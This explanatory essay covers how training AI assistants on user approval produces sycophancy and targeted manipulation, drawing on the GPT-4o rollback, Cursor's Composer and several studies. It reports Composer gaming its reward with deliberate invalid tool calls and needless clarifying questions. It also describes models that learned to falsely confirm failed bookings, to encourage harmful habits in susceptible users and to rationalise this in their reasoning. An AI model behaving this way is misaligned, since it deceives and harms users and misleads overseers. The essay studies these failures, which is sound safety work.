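OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation) late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

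In OpenAI's tests, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

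Four OpenAI employees told the New York Times that people who tried this version, which the company called HH, were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Meta had treated return visits as evidence that hearts were a good signal, but people also came back more often with this update, which OpenAI withdrew for flattering them.

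The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

Two things may explain why people in the trial liked a model that drew so many complaints. The first is that praise may well be pleasant at first and tiresome after a week. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the complaints started right away, so this can't be the whole explanation. The second is that the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, one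 of whom mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. These users may dislike flattery more than the average person in a trial does.

### How sure is OpenAI about the cause?

OpenAI says the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

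OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

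Changes can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the main reward puts an honest reply 0.24 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance by 0.1 towards flattery. With any one change, the honest reply stays ahead by 0.14. With all three, the flattering reply wins by 0.06. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

OpenAI could test the explanation directly by training the same model again without the new reward, but neither of its two posts reports doing this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly in the Times that the teams that examined the update concluded it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

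Even if that is right, the new reward was probably not the only cause of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, including the March version that the company had just restored. That version may have learned from users' clicks in some other way, since OpenAI described using clicks as part of its normal training.

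### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first responded by promising to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it described neither the changes nor the measures. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. However, HH had done well on daily return.

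In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the document that sets out how its models should behave, the company described a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is closer to users' interests, but someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. Long-term satisfaction doesn't settle that either. The user with the tax question could stay satisfied for months, until the tax office rejects the claim. (Asking people to rate advice after they have seen its consequences is one response to this.)

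OpenAI has been more specific about penalizing flattery. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On fixed prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. If the tests and the reward define sycophancy the same way, however, the tests will miss whatever the reward misses. A model that manipulates only its most susceptible users could also have a low average score.

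Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. Their model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including one for sycophancy.

OpenAI still trains on some signals from live use. GPT-5 came with a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router partly on when users switch models. Switching to the slower model shows an unstated preference for a more careful answer, and the router can use that evidence for later requests.

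A company can also use users' reactions to find an assistant's faults without using them as a reward. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to judge whether the assistant was to blame. The assistant was about twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others.

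Two of the examples concern questions. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should remove only some cells or whole rows. The assistant didn't ask, and its code deleted all of the user's data. Another assistant ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight turns in a row, when it should have taken the next step. Judging the assistants by how many questions they asked would favour the second, but both annoyed their users. This method can miss flattery, though, because it looks for drops in a user's mood and some users enjoy being flattered.

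### When Cursor's model asked too much

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on live use much more frequently. Its first such system was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

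0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Changing the two weights changes that threshold, so they affect when the model makes a suggestion as well as what it writes. With a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

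Cursor later used live training for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' reactions, update the model, test it and release it again. They prefer real users to simulated ones because programmers are much harder to simulate than computers. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

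An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of usefulness than a heart reaction, because the user has had time to find out whether the edit works. But some edits stay because nobody has checked them.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Training at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so on tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately to keep the failure from counting against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

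It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected score of −0.2, so asking scores higher, even if the answer couldn't improve the edit. With a 60% chance, guessing scores higher than asking even a useful question, as it does with hearts in the example of A and B. Scoring a question by the edit that follows it, minus a penalty for the user's time, would correct both errors.

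Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users who are trying to get something done will object. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for flattery, as the trial of HH showed. Even in Composer's case, the reward didn't stop the model from asking too many questions. The share of responses in which it edited code would have kept falling sharply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

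## When models trained on approval learn to manipulate susceptible users

OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update showed how people responded on average, but not whether the model flattered everyone a little or a few people a great deal. Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced a model that targeted only some users in simulation. They trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, including some from users who rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while behaving acceptably with everyone else.

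### Turning ratings into clicks

One simulated user describes a gambling problem to a chatbot therapist and hopes for permission to keep gambling. The chatbot is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. After it replies, another copy of the same model plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.

Williams and colleagues wanted their simulated users to give feedback only occasionally, as a company's real users do, but the simulated users were bad at this. The researchers therefore collected ratings for every conversation, counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. Training with KTO then makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated model holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats until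 the ratings stop rising.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for these conversations. None repeated within a run, so the model being trained had to learn general habits.

### What the model learned in four settings

Before this training, the model behaved acceptably in nearly every conversation, apart from some about risky decisions. It did already tend to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

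In the therapy setting, the model stopped mentioning the consequences of users' habits and began to encourage those habits. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, is thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and praises her for being proactive.

In the second setting, the user wants to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see that and tends to give a poor rating if the assistant admits the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

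In the third setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the risk. It earned reward by changing what users did, whereas in the therapy setting it gave users encouragement they already wanted.

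In the fourth setting, users ask political questions that reveal their opinions. The model came to agree strongly with every user, including those with the most extreme views. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

### Recognizing the susceptible 2%

Every user in those runs rewarded harmful replies. This is least realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. The assistant could read notes about each user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The notes described susceptible users as easily led or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Only the susceptible users gave high ratings for encouragement.

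Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The susceptible users received about as much harmful advice as they did when they made up a larger share. In a forum post about the experiments, the researchers argue that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. They point out that a language model can learn to talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris.

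The way thumbs-up examples were selected may also have helped the model learn to manipulate susceptible users. If the top sixteenth is chosen from all conversations together, and susceptible users give the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations can supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples (2 ÷ 6.25).

The model also learned to target susceptible users without notes calling them gullible. In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and Williams and colleagues changed the clues that identified them. When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the model learned faster than it had from the personality notes. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully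 in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

### How preference inference becomes exploitation

An assistant that adapts to its users makes the same kind of inference. It uses whatever it can see to estimate what sort of person it is talking to, then chooses the reply that person is likely to reward. A model can learn in this way that a worn-out student wants someone to listen while another user wants practical advice. This model learned in the same way which users would reward encouragement to gamble, since the ratings don't distinguish a harmless preference from a weakness.

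Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points compared with honest advice, and lowers anyone else's by 6. If *p* is the probability that the user is susceptible, encouragement earns more when

4 × *p* > 6 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 0.6. If half of all users are susceptible, a clue that is slightly more than 1.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough. If only 2% are susceptible, the clue has to be about 74 times as common.

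Williams and colleagues used explicit personality notes when testing a population in which 2% of users were susceptible, and tested the other clues with a population that was half susceptible. They showed that a model can target a rare group that is clearly marked, and that it can learn to find a large group through conversation alone. They didn't show that it can find a rare group from faint clues, which would be harder. An assistant that remembers months of conversations might still have strong enough evidence to find one.

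Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Here the cue was the kind of person using the assistant. Researchers usually study backdoors that an attacker has planted, but nobody planted this behaviour.

### Why a good average can hide the harm

The table shows invented scores out of 10 for a model that has learned to target 2% of its users and has become slightly better for everyone else.

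| Users | Rating before | Rating after | Interests served before | Interests served after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (2%) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone else (98%) | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Average | 6.96 | 7.53 | 7.00 | 7.37 |

Training on ratings raises the average rating. It also raises the average score for users' interests, because a gain of half a point for 98% of users outweighs a loss of six points for the 2% who are susceptible. A developer who could measure interests perfectly would still miss the problem unless they looked at the two groups separately. Reading a random sample of 50 conversations is not a reliable check either, because there is a 36% chance that none involves a susceptible user.

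Standard tests may contain no susceptible users. Williams and colleagues used two sycophancy tests. In one, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a piece of writing and says whether they like it. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on both, and on a test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely with susceptible users often showed little change.

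A reader of the forum post asked what would happen if the tests included information about a susceptible user. The researchers expected this to reveal much more sycophancy, and thought a company could afford to run such tests periodically on the stored memory of every user. They also expected the tests to miss some of the harmful behaviour.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up most of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those would have thought the model had become safer.

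They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. In the booking setting, the filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded but often missed attempts to talk users out of booking, so the model learned to do that instead. In the therapy setting, the filter worked well on individual conversations and left only mild examples. But users still gave better ratings to the slightly more encouraging replies, and the model generalized from these to replies far worse than any in its training data. Removing every harmful example isn't enough if users consistently prefer the acceptable replies that lean towards harm.

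Asking the model to explain itself didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes said thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Someone reading its reasoning for signs of bad intentions would mostly have found expressions of concern. (Such text may not reflect how the model actually arrives at its replies.)

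### How much can simulated users show?

No real person gave any of this feedback. The researchers instructed the simulated users, and some of the settings are contrived. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it and then rate their adviser more highly. Williams and colleagues admit these limitations and say they wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it occurs.

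Their main reply is that only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the susceptible ones. They think such a minority probably exists, because people enjoy agreement, judge advice before its consequences arrive and can't see everything an assistant does. A few may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't like this, but real users also react far less often. If one reply in a thousand gets a reaction, as with Meta's hearts, and 2% of reactions come from susceptible users, 100 million replies would provide 2,000 examples. A large company could collect that many, though they would be mixed with reactions given for other reasons.

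A company would also be unlikely to train on clicks alone. Meta, for example, combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The experiments with added safety data suggest that a second influence may not be enough to prevent manipulation, but they don't show what a strong reward for honesty would do.

The conversations were also only one or two turns long. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and the model became no more harmful than it did with one or two. They expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective, but they have not shown this. Short conversations also make some deception easier. For example, a customer who wrongly believes that a flight is booked can give a thumbs-up before discovering the truth.

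Testing the method on real people would have been expensive and, in settings like drug use, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues point instead to a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

### A replication with a different training method

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings, leaving out the bookings. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the simulated users susceptible. In the setting about risky decisions, only the way these users wrote showed that they were susceptible. A 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, in a message that invites approval, and a trained model tells her to go for it. A tired parent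 who says a friend suggested smoking, but asks for healthy ways to manage stress, gets advice about relaxation and seeing a doctor.

The effect of model size depended on the setting. In therapy, larger models treated susceptible users less harmfully, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the amount of targeted harm. For risky decisions and politics, larger models did more targeted harm, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to features such as the chatbot's role as a therapist and whether the model had to infer who was susceptible. In therapy, the model had notes that identified susceptible users, while in the other settings it had to infer susceptibility from the user's writing. This is consistent with the idea that models that read users better can exploit them more, but the results cover only 11 models and the settings differ in several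 ways.

In the therapy experiment, larger models got high ratings from susceptible users with replies that were much less harmful, because tone and personal attention also raised ratings.

Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which can reinforce only what the model already writes. During training, each of their models produced about 1,500 replies to susceptible users, five to each of 300 messages. If a model initially encouraged a harmful habit once in 100 replies, about 15 of the 1,500 would do so. If it did so once in 10,000, there would probably be none to reinforce. The original KTO method instead picked the best-rated replies from 160 different conversations, which gave a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data. A model's existing safety therefore offers some protection under GRPO, and it offers more when harmful replies are rarer at the start.

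### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

Experiments with real people show that many reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

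Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with an assistant for eight turns. Half talked to an assistant that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half to one that disapproved. People with the approving assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the assistant's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

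Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts in which a crowd had judged the participant's side to be wrong. The effects on people's judgment were larger in these experiments, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effects. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who hadn't.

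The experiments compare approval with disapproval because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the effect of criticism. In the live conversations, nobody knows who was in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right were not always mistaken. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they did later.

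Even so, the results suggest that users don't divide cleanly into a susceptible 2% and a safe 98%. Cheng and colleagues still found the effects after accounting for age, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be affected. Participants often described the approving assistant as objective or honest, and people who saw their adviser as more objective were influenced more. Participants probably rated the advice highly because they sincerely believed it was good, so asking users to rate more carefully may not help.

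### How Claude's users rated harmful conversations

Experiments can't show how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, rather than disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or goes on to do.

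Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it drafted messages for users to send to their partners, and the users seemed to send them word for word.

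The researchers then looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When the conversation also contained signs that the harm had happened, the pattern split:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
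|---|---|
| The user adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user's value judgments were distorted | Lower |
| The user acted against their own values | Lower |

This partly follows from how the researchers identified these cases. Signs of distorted judgments and actions often included regret, such as a user writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me", and someone who regrets following advice is likely to rate it badly. A person who has adopted a false belief still thinks it is true, so they have less reason to give a low rating. The ratings therefore seem to reflect whether users noticed the harm, and training on them would penalize only the harm users notice.

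Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part, asking Claude what to do, accepting its answers and coming back for more. The study therefore doesn't show that Claude had learned to target anyone. The ratings are also voluntary and apply to whole conversations, and they can't show how the same person would have rated a better reply. The study does establish that real feedback data contains the kind of reward that Williams and colleagues simulated.

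It also gives some idea of how many people might be at risk. About 2% of the 1.5 million conversations showed moderate or severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or the loss of a home, and potential harm was more common in these. This happens to match the 2% in the simulation, but it is a share of conversations rather than people, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice.

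Companies often train on a reward model instead of raw clicks, which may reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more replies did not much change how likely the selected answer was to be disempowering. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the preference for disempowering replies found in users' clicks, but it didn't penalise those replies either.

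## Rewarding results instead of approval: hindsight feedback and assistance games

Claude's users tended to give harmful conversations good ratings if they hadn't noticed the harm. One remedy is to collect the rating later, after the advice has had consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping advice in *RLHS*. Another is to reward the assistant for how far it advances the user's goal, without using ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AssistanceZero*, with an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

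### Rating advice after its consequences

People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. A chatbot trained on such ratings is therefore rewarded for making people too optimistic. Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until a simulated user has acted on the advice and a language model, called the world model, has predicted what happens next.

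Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot has access to the products' features, but the shopper has to ask the chatbot about them. The ratings in this example are invented and use a scale of 1 to 5.

| Reply | Rating on the spot | What happens next | Rating in hindsight | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television A has 8K | 5 | The shopper buys A and finds that it doesn't | 1 | −1 |
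| None of them has 8K | 3 | The shopper buys nothing | 3 | 0 |

Training on the first set of ratings reinforces lying, and training on the second reinforces telling the truth. The last column follows Liang and colleagues' measure of benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,850 when a suitable product was available for $1,500 scores 0.81.

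The world model can make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for lying. If the world model forecasts the outcome without using the conversation as input, praising television A doesn't improve the resolution that the simulated buyer discovers.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model acting as both the shopper and the world model. These are the results with PPO:

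| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the small model making the forecasts | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that lacked what they needed, because no other result scores below zero. Even the small model's less accurate forecasts made the average benefit positive.

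The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave them requirements such as 8K resolution, and had each use one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants decided whether to buy and then rated the chatbot. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
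| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two chatbots by their first ratings would have seen almost no difference. The gap in benefit is large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants read answers the models had generated in advance, so the result is good evidence about those answers but weaker evidence about shopping advice in general.

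In this task, a program could also have caught the lies by comparing the chatbot's claims with the product list. Hindsight is more useful against advice that misleads without a false statement. A chatbot that praises television A's colours and never mentions its resolution would pass a fact check, but the buyer would still end up with the wrong television. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this paltering and counts it among the forms of disregard for truth that RLHF made worse overall in its tests.

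### When hindsight is wrong or comes too soon

People who bought nothing in the study received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told them that no product was suitable, they would never find out, so they wouldn't penalize the mistake in their second rating. Liang and colleagues also trained a version in which the evaluator had full information, but real customers seldom have that.

The forecast can also be wrong even when it is kept separate from the conversation. An assistant can still learn to steer people towards choices that the world model overrates. In the earlier tax example, if the world model omits the fact that the company can no longer claim the loss, the simulated tax return is accepted and the bare figure earns a high rating.

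The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the part of the future left out of an *N*-step simulation can change a comparison between two assistants:

largest error = γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward per step − lowest) ÷ (1 − γ)

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 limits the total reward to 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps, but only 0.05 after fifty. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, fifty steps still leave a possible error of 60 out of 100. A television's resolution is obvious soon after purchase, while a bad tax claim may not cause problems for months. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

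Waiting for real consequences before asking users for a rating doesn't guarantee a better one either. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had acted on false beliefs, for example by filing documents or ending relationships, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Another kind of hindsight feedback needs only the user's next message. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains. The model recalculates the probability of each word in its reply given the complaint, and training penalizes the words that become less likely. This suits mistakes that users can see immediately, but a shopper deceived about a television won't know to complain until it arrives.

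### Sharing a goal that only one player knows

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that only the person knows at the start. Both players try to maximize

E[sum over steps *t* of γ^(*t*−1) × R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; goal)]

In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's goal and not on their opinion, so the assistant gains nothing by convincing them that a failed job went well. It also has a reason to ask, watch or wait when it is unsure. Given a fixed model of the person's behaviour, finding the best assistant means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the goal is hidden.

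In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the person can see a plan of a house and the assistant can't. They build together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. Some useful work, such as digging out a foundation the person has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

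If the assistant has a probability *p* of placing the right block, its expected immediate reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), so it should place a block only when *p* is above one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so PPO soon taught it to build almost nothing. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the simulated person's actions as well as the assistant's. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

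AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. One neural network makes four predictions: a good next action, the total reward still to come, the block that belongs in each space, and the person's next action. The last two replace information AlphaZero gets from the rules of a game. A tree search uses all four to simulate sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones. After each batch of practice games, the network learns to choose the moves the search rated highly and to predict the actual houses and the person's actual moves.

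If the network gives a 70% chance that the next space in a wall contains a plank, placing one has an expected reward of 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the person's next few blocks make the plan clearer. A correction is also evidence. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

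| Assistant | House completed (%) | Simulated person's block actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

Switching off the search after training made no difference to these results. The search mattered because it produced better examples to learn from.

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a model that had learned to imitate one. The imitation model was a weak comparison because, beyond its earlier training on simulated building, it had only nine recorded games of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant with RLHF, because a move in Minecraft is hard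 to judge in isolation. The study therefore shows that an assistant can learn to play a large assistance game, but it doesn't show that this works better than RLHF.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as moves in an assistance game. The hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

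Much of this already exists in CollabLLM and in Pranav M R and colleagues' work on picture requests. Both train the assistant's replies directly, without a separate prediction of the goal. Roughly the same approach failed in Minecraft. It probably works better in conversation because a language model has already learned much about what people want and conversations have far fewer steps.

REVOIR is closer to AssistanceZero's design because it plans with explicit guesses about the user's goal, but it looks only one exchange ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have tested it only with simulated users. Prior knowledge of people's goals helped in the household tasks, where REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences without examples and 56.0% when given examples of other users' preferences.

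A judge who knows the task should be harder to fool than a user, but can reward only what the task description includes, as in the tax example. This problem doesn't arise in Minecraft because the plan specifies every block.

### Misreading the person

An assistant can infer a person's goal from an action only if it knows how people with different goals would act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person building one of two shapes, who can put the next block on the side or on top. Suppose the shapes are equally likely, and the person puts the block on the side. An assistant that takes this as a deliberate signal will be certain the person is building the first shape. But if people building the first shape always start on the side, and people building the second do so half the time, the probability of the first shape is only two-thirds.

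An assistant can do harm if its model of the person is wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. When the assistant ignored this learning and treated their choices as nearly optimal, they did worse in almost every case than they would have with no assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person being helped. One trained only to earn reward finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that imitated people chose more realistic moves but built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with search and finished 44%. It relied on only 18 recorded games by five people, which was enough for a narrow task with a visible plan. There are many more ways to misread someone in conversation, and simulated users are often unrealistically cooperative.

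*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes Empower, a coding assistant that avoids guessing the programmer's goal. It writes the longest continuation that a language model scores as sufficiently predictable, then leaves the next decision to the programmer. This reduces the risk of imposing a wrong guess, but Empower also can't supply an unusual detail that the programmer wants and hasn't mentioned.

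### Which preferences should count?

So far the person's goal has stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks what an assistant should do if its actions can change what people want. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have soothed her worries about her health until she no longer wanted to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

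Their model adds the person's preferences to the situation that the assistant can affect. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences to use when scoring the assistant:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The assistant gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| Those at the start | The person can't change their mind |
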